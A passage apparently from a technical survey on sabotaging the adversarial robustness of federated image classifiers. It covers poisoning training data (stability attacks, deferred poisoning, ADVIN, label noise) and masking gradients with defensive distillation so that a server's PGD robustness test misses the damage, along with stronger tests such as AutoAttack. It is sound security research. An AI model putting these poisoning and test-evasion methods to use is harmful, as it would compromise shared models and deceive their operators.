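An attacked input can look exactly like an ordinary input from the other class. If an attacker reverses the weak features of an input with label +1 and a correct strong feature, the result is indistinguishable from an unaltered input with label −1 whose strong feature is wrong. A very accurate classifier must classify the unaltered input as −1, so it also classifies the attacked one as −1.

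Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that real image collections don't have this overlap. They measured the distance between images from different classes as the largest difference in any single pixel value. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images from different classes are 0.212 apart, while attacks usually change each pixel value by at most 0.031. If every pair of classes is at least 2r apart, a classifier that picks the nearest class stays correct under any change smaller than r, so in principle a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists for such data. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods.

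I find it hard to see the two results as contradictory.

 

The first paper shows that a trade-off between accuracy and robustness is unavoidable for some data, and the second that it probably isn't for the standard benchmarks. Neither provides a way to train the ideal classifier. A nearest-class rule requires the full extent of each class, but training sets contain only samples. In Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, ordinary training gave 93.81% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gave 83.51% clean and 43.51% robust. The adversarially trained network's robust accuracy was about 50 points higher on its training images than on test images, so much of the problem lay in generalising to new images.

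Robust models still lagged behind ordinary ones in clean accuracy in 2026. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 published robust models with ordinary ones, and none matched the best ordinary model's clean accuracy. The average gap between robust models and ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture ranged from 3.5 to 17.5 points across four benchmark settings. The most robust CIFAR-10 model, from 2024, reached 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy, far above the federated results of 2020. The best ordinary model reached 99.5% clean accuracy.

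Giving unaltered images more weight in training doesn't reliably remove the conflict either. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026), this raised a larger network's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.19% to 94.56% but lowered its robust accuracy at 8/255 from 48.27% to 46.63%. Both accuracies rose slightly for a smaller network.

A saboteur only needs an accurate, non-robust model to exist, and ordinary training produces one, whether or not accuracy and robustness must conflict. If better methods closed the accuracy gap between robust and non-robust models, clean accuracy would be even less useful for telling them apart. At present, an unexplained rise in clean accuracy might be a weak sign of an attack. The one-shot attack by Kim and colleagues raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, CelebA (by 1.3 points) and FakeNewsNet (by 5.8), but lowered it on CIFAR-100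 (by 2.6). Results also varied between participants, with standard deviations of 5 to 8 points. A participant who tested the model on the same images every round might notice the jump, but would have little reason to complain about higher accuracy.

### Between a hardened network and an ordinary one

The table of intermediate weights suggests that a model can lose robustness without any drop in clean accuracy. Kim and colleagues mixed a hardened model G with an ordinary model R, using weights (1 − λ)G + λR, and found the same pattern on all four data sets. Research on connecting independently trained networks, such as *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness* (2020), looks for curved paths between them along which accuracy stays high. Here, accuracy stayed high along the straight line between G and R.

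Kim and colleagues then compared the two models layer by layer. They gave corresponding layers the same input and measured the cosine similarity of their outputs, which is 1 when the outputs point in exactly the same direction. Most layers scored above 0.95. On CIFAR-10, the clearest exceptions were convolutional layers 1 and 17.

Two outputs of equal length with a similarity of 0.95 still differ by about 32% of that length. Such differences can also build up from layer to layer. In a second test, the models received the same input only at the first layer, and each later layer received the output of the previous layer in its own network. The outputs drifted apart, especially for adversarial inputs.

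Other comparisons of robust and ordinary networks give different results depending on the method. Balogh and Jelasity (2023) used stitching, which joins the first part of one network to the second part of another through a small trained converter, and found that the two kinds are functionally similar. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) applied a stricter version of the test and found differences.

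### Is robustness stored in a few layers?

Kim and colleagues concluded from the similarity scores that robustness is embedded in the few layers that differ most. To test this, they replaced five of the hardened network's 21 layers with the same layers from the ordinary network. For FakeNewsNet, they replaced one of five layers. The figures are percentages.

| Data set | Clean, before | Clean, after | Robust, before | Robust, after |
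|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 80.5 | 57.2 | 42.7 | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 41.5 | 27.9 | 10.6 | 0.8 |
| CelebA | 80.9 | 76.6 | 51.6 | 10.1 |
| FakeNewsNet | 72.8 | 78.1 | 38.0 | 14.6 |

Robust accuracy collapsed on every dataset, but on CIFAR-10 clean accuracy also fell by 23 points. The swap evidently damaged the network in general, and some of the lost robustness must be due to that damage. The damage can't explain all of the loss, because robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 53% of clean accuracy before the swap to only 15% afterwards. CelebA and FakeNewsNet are better evidence that robustness can collapse while clean accuracy holds, since clean accuracy fell by just four points on CelebA and rose on FakeNewsNet.

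The general damage probably has two causes. First, the layers around a swapped layer have adapted to the old layer's outputs, which is why swaps between networks normally need a converter, according to the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023). Second, some layers matter more than others to everything a network does. *Are All Layers Created Equal?* (2019) reset individual layers of simple networks to their untrained weights and found the first layer very sensitive and the rest much less so. Kim and colleagues included the first layer among the five they swapped. Swapping five of the more similar layers as a comparison would help to separate a loss of robustness from general damage.

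Retraining avoids the mismatch because the new layers can adapt to the old ones. In *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, Siddiqui and Breuel (2021) divided networks into six modules, then reset and retrained some of them while leaving the rest unchanged. When they retrained the first two modules of a hardened CIFAR-10 network on ordinary images, its robustness disappeared and its clean accuracy barely changed. Adversarially retraining only the late modules of an ordinary network did not make it robust. No single layer accounted for the effect. In one network, the contributions accumulated over the first seven layers, and on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the middle modules also mattered.

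*Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) measured how much the loss on adversarial examples could rise if one layer's weights changed by up to 10% of their overall size. In a hardened CIFAR-10 network, the most critical layer was near the end, which differs from Siddiqui and Breuel's result. The two rankings needn't agree, because this one is based on the worst effect of a small change, whereas Siddiqui and Breuel measured the effect of complete retraining.

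These experiments support the claim that changing only a few layers can remove robustness. They don't show that robustness is stored in those layers or that protecting them would preserve it, and this limitation matters for the layer-wise defence that Kim and colleagues built on their similarity scores.

### Losing robustness without an attacker

If using weak features lowers the loss in ordinary training, then ordinary training should also erode the robustness of a model that already has some. In the worked example, the robust classifier starts with a weight of zero on each of the 300 weak features. Further training on unaltered inputs raises these weights together, which lowers the loss. When each weight reaches 0.025, the classifier has lost nearly half of its robustness.

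Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned hardened networks on ordinary images, one layer at a time. Clean accuracy improved whichever layer they tuned, but robustness held only when they tuned the least critical one. By mixing the fine-tuned weights with the original ones, they gained around 1.5 points of clean accuracy without losing robustness. They take this as evidence against the view that accurate and robust classifiers need fundamentally different features.

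Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, tracked this process in more detail in vision transformers that had only had ordinary training. On Caltech256, a set of everyday-object photographs, clean accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 training steps. Robust accuracy peaked at about 25% around step 400, then fell to about 10%, even though the attack budget was only 1/255. The early rise is expected because the model must learn the new classes before it can classify any images correctly, attacked or not. The later fall is consistent with the model then learning weak features. Robustness declined somewhat more slowly with methods that adjusted only parts in or around the attention layers, which combine information from different regions of the image.

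Slower training may help, but the evidence comes from a kind of robustness that doesn't involve evasion attacks. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (2024) found that lower learning rates (smaller training steps) reduced the loss of robustness but didn't prevent it once the model had fitted the new data. The exception was the training algorithm AdamW with a learning rate of 0.00001, which preserved robustness.

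In a federation, a participant who skips the adversarial examples to save computing time would therefore tend to pull the shared model in the same direction as a saboteur. The saboteur's update may be larger, but the direction of an update alone doesn't show whether the participant is malicious.

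## Can poisoned data alone do it, and how much is needed?

An attacker who can alter only training examples has less power than one who can choose the weights it sends to the server. It can't multiply its update by 40, and any weakness it introduces through the data has to survive adversarial training.

Many poisons fail against adversarial training. Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020), in *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?*, altered the ship photographs in CIFAR-10 so that an ordinarily trained network recognised 0.4% of ships instead of 92.7%. When they used the same photographs with a training method that includes adversarial examples, the figure fell only from 79.5% to 75.0%. The attacker therefore has to design the poison with adversarial training in mind. Between 2020 and 2024, researchers found several ways to do this and tested them on centrally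 trained models. Their results show how the damage depends on the share of altered data, but not how federated averaging would change it.

### Weak features that survive adversarial training

Tao and colleagues call their method a stability attack. Their feature model, with one strong feature, 300 weak ones and the same numbers as before, is the easiest place to see how it works. A classifier adversarially trained with a budget of 0.2 normally does not use the weak features, because PGD makes them point to the wrong label.

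The attacker shifts every feature of every training example by 0.2 towards the example's correct label. The table shows the resulting feature averages for examples labelled +1.

| Data | Strong feature | Each weak feature |
|---|---|---|
| Original training data | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Original training data after PGD | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| Altered training data | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Altered training data after PGD | 1.0 | 0.1 |
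| Unaltered test data under attack | 0.8 | −0.1 |

The fourth row is the same as the first. PGD uses its whole budget undoing the attacker's shift, so adversarial training on the altered data amounts to ordinary training on the original data. Tao and colleagues proved that the best linear classifier here is the ordinary one, which relies on all the weak features. Test images don't contain the shift, so an evasion attack still reverses their weak features, and the classifier has almost no robustness.

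Shifting the features the other way, towards the wrong label, does no harm. The weak features then average −0.1 in the training data, and PGD can move them by 0.2 in either direction. Giving them any weight doesn't help a classifier, so adversarial training ignores them. Alterations do harm when they make training examples look easier.

Because real images have no ready list of features to shift, Tao and colleagues ran PGD in reverse. For each training image, they looked for the change of at most 8/255 per pixel that most reduced a separate model's loss on the correct label. The attack worked best when this separate model was itself slightly robust, after ten passes of adversarial training with a budget of 2/255. The next table shows the effect on networks adversarially trained at 8/255 when all the training images were altered. The figures are percentages. Robust accuracy is accuracy under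 AutoAttack, a standard combination of several evasion attacks that is harder to withstand than PGD alone.

| Data set | Clean, original data | Clean, altered data | Robust, original data | Robust, altered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.17 | 88.07 | 46.99 | 35.44 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 93.95 | 96.06 | 50.50 | 35.43 |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.15 | 62.22 | 24.30 | 18.74 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 49.34 | 55.92 | 18.54 | 12.53 |

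Clean accuracy rose on every data set, as the feature model predicts. Robust accuracy fell by 23% to 32% of its original value, a serious loss but much smaller than the near-total loss in the feature model. One likely reason is that real features vary in strength, and a shift of 8/255 preserves only some of those that adversarial training would remove. The one-shot replacement by Kim and colleagues did far more damage.

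The attacker doesn't need to know which network the victim will train. Images altered using ResNet-18 also weakened five other architectures. One was MobileNetV2, which Kim and colleagues used in their experiments. Its robust accuracy against 20 steps of PGD fell from 48.51% to 35.58%, while its clean accuracy rose from 80.83% to 87.04%. A larger training budget counters the attack but lowers clean accuracy.

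Tao and colleagues mostly assume that the attacker controls all the training data. They have in mind an organisation that publishes a data set but doesn't want competitors to train a robust model on it. In a federation, that much control would require a source that all participants share, such as a public data set or a common supplier of images.

### Raising the curvature of the loss

He, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Deferred Poisoning*, tried to make the loss rise more steeply around each example. They call the attack deferred because the model seems normal during training and validation, and the harm appears only once it is in use.

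For a small change h to an input x, the loss changes by approximately

$$L(x+h) - L(x) \approx \nabla L(x)^T h + \tfrac{1}{2}\, h^T H h$$

H is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves as the pixels change. When the model has fitted an example well, the gradient there is close to zero and the second term dominates. That term adds at most ½σ‖h‖², where σ is the largest singular value of H. If σ is 2, a change of length 0.1 can raise the loss by at most 0.01. If σ is 200, the same change can raise it by 1. The loss at x and the error rate on unaltered images can be equally low in both cases.

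The attacker looks for weights θ and a small change δ to each image that solve

$$\min_{\theta,\,\delta}\; L(f_\theta(x), y) + L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y) - \mathrm{tr}(H^T H) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The first two terms keep the model accurate on the original and altered images, while the third rewards curvature at the altered image. The trace of HᵀH is the sum of H's squared singular values. With n pixel values, σ is at least √(tr(HᵀH)/n), so a large enough trace guarantees a large σ. The method alternates between training the weights and adjusting the images. Computing the full Hessian took about 8 seconds, so He and colleagues replaced it with the product of H and a single vector, which took 0.008 seconds. Altering all of CIFAR-10 this way took about four hours.

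This procedure controls the curvature of the attacker's own model. The victim trains a new model on the altered images, and the formula doesn't guarantee that it will have the same curvature. In the experiments, the victim's model often became more fragile anyway. He and colleagues measured fragility by the smallest change that fools the model, as a percentage of the size of the image. On Tiny-ImageNet, a ResNet-18 kept its clean accuracy of 72%, but the smallest successful change fell from 0.50% to 0.42% with PGD and from 0.28% to 0.09% with DeepFool, an attack that searches for the nearest class boundary.

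The attack was less stealthy on CIFAR-10. The smallest successful PGD change for another network, VGG16, fell from 0.94% to 0.50%, but clean accuracy also fell from 89% to 75%. The poisoned network was also sensitive to random noise. It correctly classified 45% of test images with added Gaussian noise, compared with 80% for a network trained on the original data. An operator could therefore discover the problem by testing it on slightly noisy photographs, without running an evasion attack.

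These results are weak evidence about hardened models, because most of the victims had only ordinary training. The evasion tests also seem to have been mild. An unpoisoned VGG16 still classified 71% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under PGD, whereas ordinary networks scored 0% in the tests by Tao and colleagues. In one experiment, however, He and colleagues trained VGG16 adversarially on the altered images. The smallest successful FGSM change was 0.71%, compared with 1.86% for an ordinary network trained on the original images. So standard adversarial training didn't repair the damage when the attacker had altered every training image, although a training penalty on curvature repaired most of it.

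### When the attacker controls only part of the data

An attack that makes no attempt to preserve clean accuracy should show roughly how much damage poisoned data can do. *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2021) presents one called ADVIN, which adds features of one class to all the images of another without changing the labels. For example, every cat picture might get deer features, so that the model learns to treat them as a sign of a cat. Earlier poisons used features so weak that adversarial training discarded them. ADVIN creates its features with an adversarially trained model and allows changes of up to 32/255, four times the victim's training budget.

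Altering every CIFAR-10 training image with ADVIN reduced robust accuracy from 51.71% to 0.57% and clean accuracy from 85.14% to 56.52%. Participants with clean test images would notice the drop immediately, but anyone who looked only at the training figures would miss it, because robust accuracy on the altered training images was over 95%.

The next table compares the three attacks on CIFAR-10 by the share of training data altered. All figures are percentages. Robust accuracy is measured against 20-step PGD. For deferred poisoning, the table instead gives the smallest PGD change that fools the model, so a lower figure also means a weaker model.

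| Share altered | Stability attack: robust | Stability attack: clean | ADVIN: robust | ADVIN: clean | Deferred: smallest change | Deferred: clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.63 | 82.17 | 51.71 | 85.14 | 0.94 | 89 |
| 20 | 50.56 | 82.72 | 51.64 | 84.69 | 0.97 | 88 |
| 40 | 49.20 | 85.29 | 48.68 | 84.25 | 0.71 | 87 |
| 60 | 46.98 | 86.46 | 44.47 | 82.57 | 0.65 | 86 |
| 80 | 43.66 | 88.30 | 37.92 | 80.57 | 0.63 | 83 |
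| 100 | 37.61 | 88.07 | 0.57 | 56.52 | 0.50 | 75 |

With 20% of the data poisoned, the stability attack and ADVIN each lowered robust accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. Deferred poisoning reduced the smallest change needed to fool the model when tested with DeepFool, but increased it with PGD and FGSM. With 40% poisoned, deferred poisoning reduced it by 24% to 39% on all three tests, while clean accuracy fell by only two percentage points. This is the strongest result for a partial attack in the table, but the attacked model was again an ordinary one.

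Even a small amount of clean data limits the damage. Altering 80% of the data with ADVIN lowered robust accuracy by about 14 points, and altering the remaining 20% as well lowered it by another 37.

The feature model suggests why a minority of altered examples achieves so little. After PGD, the weak features average 0.1 on altered examples and −0.1 on the others. If the attacker has altered a share s of the data, the overall average is

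$$0.1\,s - 0.1\,(1-s) = 0.1\,(2s-1)$$

This is positive only if s is more than one half. Below that, the weak features are misleading on average, and adversarial training still lowers the loss by ignoring them. The calculation is rough, and the threshold depends on the numbers chosen. Real networks lose robustness gradually, as the table shows.

Removing poisoned images from the training data can make a model less robust. When Tao and colleagues trained only on the clean 80% of the data, robust accuracy was 49.78%, compared with 50.56% when they included the poisoned 20%. That difference is small enough to be chance, but it was larger when most of the data were poisoned. With only 20% of the data clean, training on the clean part alone gave 37.99%, and training on everything gave 43.66%. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern with ADVIN.

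In a federation of 40 participants with equal amounts of data, eight participants would hold 20% of it. Five colluders, the number in the 2023 unhardening experiments, would hold 12.5%, which is below the lowest share in the table.

Poisoned data move the model much less when the attacker cannot scale up its update, as the single-weight example from the replacement attack shows. Suppose honest data pull the weight towards 1, poisoned data pull it towards 0.2, and every participant moves the same fraction of the way in each round. If 12.5% of the participants have poisoned data, the weight settles at 0.125 × 0.2 + 0.875 × 1 = 0.9. In the earlier calculation, a single attacker who scaled up its update could hold the weight at 0.27. A real federation might behave differently, because the poisoned images would be concentrated in a few participants' updates instead of mixed into every batch.

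### Smaller shares against narrower targets

Attackers need less poisoned data if they only want to weaken the model on one class or one image. Mehra and colleagues did this to models with certificates, which are proofs that no input change within a stated limit can alter a prediction.

The certificates came from randomized smoothing. To classify an image, this method adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of it, runs the network on each copy and chooses the most common answer. If the most common class has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up has probability $p_B$, the answer can't change as long as the ℓ2 length of the alteration is less than

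$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ at 0.25 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the certified radius r is 0.32. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, it is 0.06. A poisoner can therefore shrink this radius by making the network less consistent on noisy copies. The proof remains valid but covers a smaller range of changes.

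The attack is an optimisation problem with two levels:

$$\min_{u}\; R(D_{\mathrm{val}}; \theta^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_\theta\, L_{\mathrm{robust}}(D_{\mathrm{clean}} \cup D_{\mathrm{poison}}(u); \theta)$$

At the lower level, the victim trains a model θ* on the clean and poisoned data with a robust training method. At the upper level, the attacker chooses the poisoned images u to minimise R, the average certified radius of a class on separate validation images. Solving this exactly would require retraining the network for every candidate change. Mehra and colleagues instead used second derivatives of the training loss to estimate how the trained weights would change with the images. They also periodically restarted the network from new random weights so that the poison wouldn't depend on one network.

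The attack altered every training image of the ship class in CIFAR-10 by at most 0.03 per pixel (about 8/255) and left the labels correct. The next table shows the results for ships at σ = 0.25. The first training method only adds noise to the training images, MACER directly maximises the certified radius, and SmoothAdv is adversarial training adapted to smoothing.

| Training method | Radius, clean data | Radius, poisoned data | Accuracy on ships, clean data (%) | Accuracy on ships, poisoned data (%) |
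|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 0.521 | 0.059 | 85.8 | 26.8 |
| MACER | 0.593 | 0.379 | 83.8 | 72.4 |
| SmoothAdv | 0.504 | 0.271 | 78.8 | 55.8 |

The average radius fell by 89%, 36% and 46%. The paper's headline loss of more than 30% holds for all its CIFAR-10 settings with these methods, but some losses on MNIST were closer to 25%.

This attack altered every ship in the training data, but ships make up only about a tenth of that data, so it altered a much smaller share than the general attacks did. The accuracy columns count the ships that the smoothed classifier gets right with any radius above zero, which is essentially its clean accuracy on ships. The attack reduced this by 11 to 59 points. If the other nine classes were unaffected, overall accuracy would fall by only about one to six points, which participants might overlook unless they tested each class separately.

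Mehra and colleagues also analysed what happens to a simple linear classifier when only part of a class is poisoned. If the allowed changes are large enough, altering a fraction α of the class by ε has the same effect as altering the whole class by αε. An attacker who can alter only half the images would have to change each one twice as much to get the same effect, which makes the changes easier to see.

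Weakening the model's resistance on a single test image takes even less poisoned data. For each of five test images of birds, Mehra and colleagues altered the 500 most similar training images, or 1% of CIFAR-10, by up to 0.06 per pixel. The average certified radius of the five targets fell from 0.63 to 0.26. One of 40 equal participants would hold about 1,250 images, which is more than enough, but they would have to include the ones most similar to the target.

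Zhang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks*, made adversarially trained models misclassify a chosen test image without altering it. They altered training images so that training on them pushed the weights in the same direction as training on the chosen image with a false label. Altering 4% of CIFAR-10 worked in 62.5% of trials and left clean and robust accuracy over the whole test set almost unchanged.

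The conditions favoured the attacker, who could change pixels by 16/255 while the victim trained against changes of only 2/255. The poison also depended heavily on the architecture. Images made with ResNet-18 never caused a VGG-11 network to misclassify the unaltered target. Longer training made the attack stronger. In one case with 1% of the data altered, the attack always failed after 40 passes over the data and always succeeded after 80, by which time the model had begun to overfit.

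These attacks require the attacker to choose the target before training. They don't weaken the model in general, so an outsider who wants to fool it later with some other image gains nothing from them.

### Wrong labels

Wrong labels in the training data (label noise) can also make a model fragile, and producing them takes no optimisation. Large networks can memorise many wrong labels and still classify most new examples correctly, which researchers call benign overfitting. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) showed that this overfitting can be harmful when the model faces adversarial examples. A network that has memorised a cat picture mislabelled "dog" typically has a small region around that picture where it predicts "dog". Other cat pictures lie outside the region and are classified correctly, but an attacker may be able to alter a nearby one so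 that it falls inside.

They proved a version of this for data that fall into N small clusters, each containing a single class. Suppose each cluster holds at least a fraction c/N of the data, and a share q of the labels is wrong. If the number of training examples m satisfies

$$m \ge \frac{N}{q\,c}\,\log\frac{N}{\delta}$$

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every cluster contains a mislabelled example. Any classifier that fits all the training labels is then vulnerable throughout the clusters, to changes no larger than a cluster's diameter.

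This result depends on the number of wrong labels, qm, not their share of the data. With 100 equally large clusters and δ at 0.01, about 920 wrong labels are enough, which is 10% of a data set of 9,200 examples but only 1% of one with 92,000. In principle, then, a small share of wrong labels can do general damage if the data set is large. In the experiments above, none of the attacks on image features did general damage with a small share.

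The experiments by Sanyal and colleagues qualitatively agree with the theorem. They gave random labels to part of MNIST and trained networks in the ordinary way. As the share of random labels grew, errors under PGD attacks rose sharply, while errors on unaltered images rose much more slowly. In a simpler version with two digits, most adversarial examples were close to mislabelled training examples of the opposite class. The network learned the correct labels first and the wrong ones later, so stopping training early reduced the vulnerability.

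Adversarial training is a more relevant test, and it offers some protection. Sanyal and colleagues assigned random labels to 15% of MNIST's 60,000 training images, or 9,000 images. Ordinary training fitted every label, whereas adversarial training left 997 examples unfitted, 994 of which had random labels. But about 8,100 of the random labels would have been wrong, since one in ten is correct by chance, so the adversarially trained network must have memorised around 7,000 wrong labels. This count doesn't measure how much robustness the network lost as a result.

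Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, dropped the strong assumption that data form neat clusters. They proved that, with enough examples, any classifier that fits all the noisy labels is vulnerable on at least a quarter of the data. The number of examples required depends on how many small balls are needed to cover the data distribution, which can be enormous for images. By their estimate, the theorem would need about 10⁷⁸⁴ training images to explain an effect already visible with 50,000 images from MNIST. They also showed that the result can't be improved much without further assumptions, because some classifiers can fit wrong labels and remain robust. They attribute the gap between the theorem and the MNIST result to real networks' tendency to memorise wrong labels in a particularly fragile way. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting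 for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion in another theoretical model, where fitting noise makes a classifier highly vulnerable even though the true relationship between inputs and outputs is robust.

An attacker may gain less than expected from choosing which labels to corrupt. Paleka and Sanyal found that flipping labels at random guarantees at least half as much vulnerability as the worst possible choice of mislabelled examples, if the evasion attack has twice the budget and the data set is larger by a logarithmic factor.

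Paleka and Sanyal trained networks on a version of CIFAR-10 in which people had mislabelled about 9% of the images. These networks were almost as robust as networks trained on the correct labels, while the same share of random errors did much more harm. People mostly mislabel unusual images, and few other images are similar enough for an attacker to push into the region the network misclassifies. A saboteur would do more harm by mislabelling typical images, although a human reviewer would also spot those errors most easily.

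## Can the damage be hidden from a robustness test?

A server that holds some labelled images can run PGD on the shared model after every round and reject any version whose robust accuracy has collapsed. The one-shot replacement by Kim and colleagues would fail this test because it left a CIFAR-10 model with 0.4% robust accuracy. To pass the test, a saboteur needs a model that withstands the server's attack but not some other attack.

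### How a fragile model can pass a PGD test

PGD searches for images that fool a model by following the gradient of the loss. If the gradients carry no usable information, PGD can't find these images even though they still exist. Researchers call this gradient masking.

The last step of a classifier makes masking easy. The network computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

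$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

T is a constant called the temperature, which is normally 1. The predicted class is the one with the largest logit, whatever the temperature. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability, and at T = 1 its gradient with respect to the input is

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\, \nabla_x z_i$$

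If the model is completely certain of the correct class y, then $p_y$ is 1, the other probabilities are 0, and every term vanishes.

Suppose a model gives the correct class a logit of 2 and the only other class a logit of 0. The wrong class has a probability of 0.12, and PGD has a gradient to follow. Multiplying all the model's logits by 100 lowers that probability to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient and its sign are then exactly zero for every pixel, so PGD never moves the image from its starting point. The scaled model still gives the same answer as the original to every input, so the same altered images fool both.

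Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 defence. The model correctly classified 81.30% of unaltered images and 79.67% under an improved PGD attack on the cross-entropy loss, but other attacks reduced its accuracy to 40.22%. Dividing the logits by a constant also made ordinary PGD much more effective.

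Defensive distillation produces oversized logits through training. Its inventors meant it as a defence against evasion attacks, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes the procedure:

1. Train a "teacher" network with a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Relabel the training images with the teacher's probabilities at that temperature.
3. Train a second network of the same shape on the new labels, again at that temperature.
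4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network.

During training with defensive distillation, the softmax divides the logits by T = 100, so the network learns to produce much larger ones. After training, the softmax no longer divides them. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), Carlini and Wagner defeated the defence by dividing the logits by T again when computing the gradient. They concluded that a distilled network is no more secure than a standard one.

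### The distillation attack on Krum

Zizzo and colleagues turned this failed defence into an attack in 2020. They used the same federation of 51 participants as in their other experiments and made 24 (47%) malicious, the most Krum can tolerate. Krum suits the attacker because it selects one participant's update and applies it unchanged.

Each attacker started from the current shared model and applied defensive distillation using its own data and a temperature of 100. When the attackers retrained all the weights, Krum rejected their updates because they differed too much from the honest ones. The attackers therefore retrained only the layer with the fewest weights, which was enough to mask the gradients.

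The table compares Krum's results, in per cent, with and without the attack. "Rescaled" means the evasion attack divided the logits before computing gradients. "Transfer" means it built the altered images on a different model.

| Data set | Malicious participants | Clean | Robust, standard PGD | Robust, rescaled | Robust, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | None | 97.41 | 81.82 | – | – |
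| MNIST | 24 of 51 | 88.42 | 81.99 | 0.29 | 12.64 |
| Fashion-MNIST | None | 85.49 | 70.02 | – | – |
| Fashion-MNIST | 24 of 51 | 77.33 | 67.41 | 4.19 | 33.74 |

On MNIST, a server that relied on standard PGD would have measured 81.99% robust accuracy, slightly more than without an attack, but the true figure was at most 0.29%. The deception took about 15 rounds to stabilise on MNIST and 100 on Fashion-MNIST.

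The attackers were less successful at keeping clean accuracy normal. It fell by nine points on MNIST and eight on Fashion-MNIST. An operator who knew Krum's usual accuracy on these datasets would probably notice the drop, but might blame it on Krum or the participants' data because the robustness test showed no problem.

The attack failed against trimmed mean and Bulyan. Both rules blend many participants' values for each weight, and distillation needs more precise control over the weights than that allows. (Both rules have other weaknesses, which Zizzo and colleagues exploited with a different attack.)

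Plain averaging offers no such protection. The calculation for replacing the joint model works for any target model, so one participant in 40 could in principle install a distilled model instead of a plainly trained one. Combining model replacement with distillation in this way seems to be untested.

### Stronger attacks as tests

A server can avoid this particular trap by using an attack that ignores the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein included one in AutoAttack, the combination of attacks that Tao and colleagues used to measure the effect of their poisoned data. It replaces cross-entropy with a ratio:

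$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

The denominator is the difference between the largest and the third-largest logit. For logits of 5, 3 and 1, with the first class correct, the ratio is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying all three logits by 100 leaves the ratio at −0.5, so the factor that distillation introduces cancels out. AutoAttack uses a variant that aims for a chosen wrong class, and the factor cancels there too.

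AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step sizes, one using cross-entropy loss and the other using the difference of logits ratio loss. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change to the image that alters the model's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and keeps those that bring the model closer to a wrong answer. It doesn't use gradients, so masking the gradients doesn't stop it.

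Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 published models without random components. For 48 of them, robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. One CIFAR-10 model classified 89.48% of images correctly under the cross-entropy version of PGD and 0.00% under the version with the ratio.

Nobody had sabotaged those models. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, even TRADES, a well-established variant of adversarial training, masks gradients under some settings. Masking is therefore a good reason to distrust a model, but it doesn't prove that a participant is malicious.

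AutoAttack would very probably have exposed the attack on Krum, since rescaling the logits alone brought robust accuracy close to zero. It is still the standard tool of RobustBench, the reference benchmark for robust models, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). But its settings are fixed and public, so a saboteur can test a model against it before sending an update. Croce and Hein, who developed AutoAttack, recommended it only as a minimum test.

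Current advice is to do more than run one standard tool. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) warns that measured robustness is particularly sensitive to how the evaluator configures the attack. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) repeats the advice of a 2019 checklist to use varied attacks, check that each has converged, and design adaptive attacks for the particular defence. If distillation is suspected, an adaptive attack can be as simple as PGD with the logits divided by several different constants.

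The computation required is a reason not to run the full set every round. AutoAttack can take up to 1,900 gradient-based iterations and 5,000 further queries per image, while ordinary PGD often uses ten steps. A sample of 100 images would still reveal a collapse, because the standard error of robust accuracy would be at most five percentage points, much smaller than a fall from 82% to almost nothing.

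### Certificates as a test

Unlike a failed attack, however strong, a certificate proves that a model is robust for a given image and perturbation budget. In *Certified Federated Adversarial Training*, Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues (2021) used certificates to detect the kind of sabotage they had demonstrated a year earlier.

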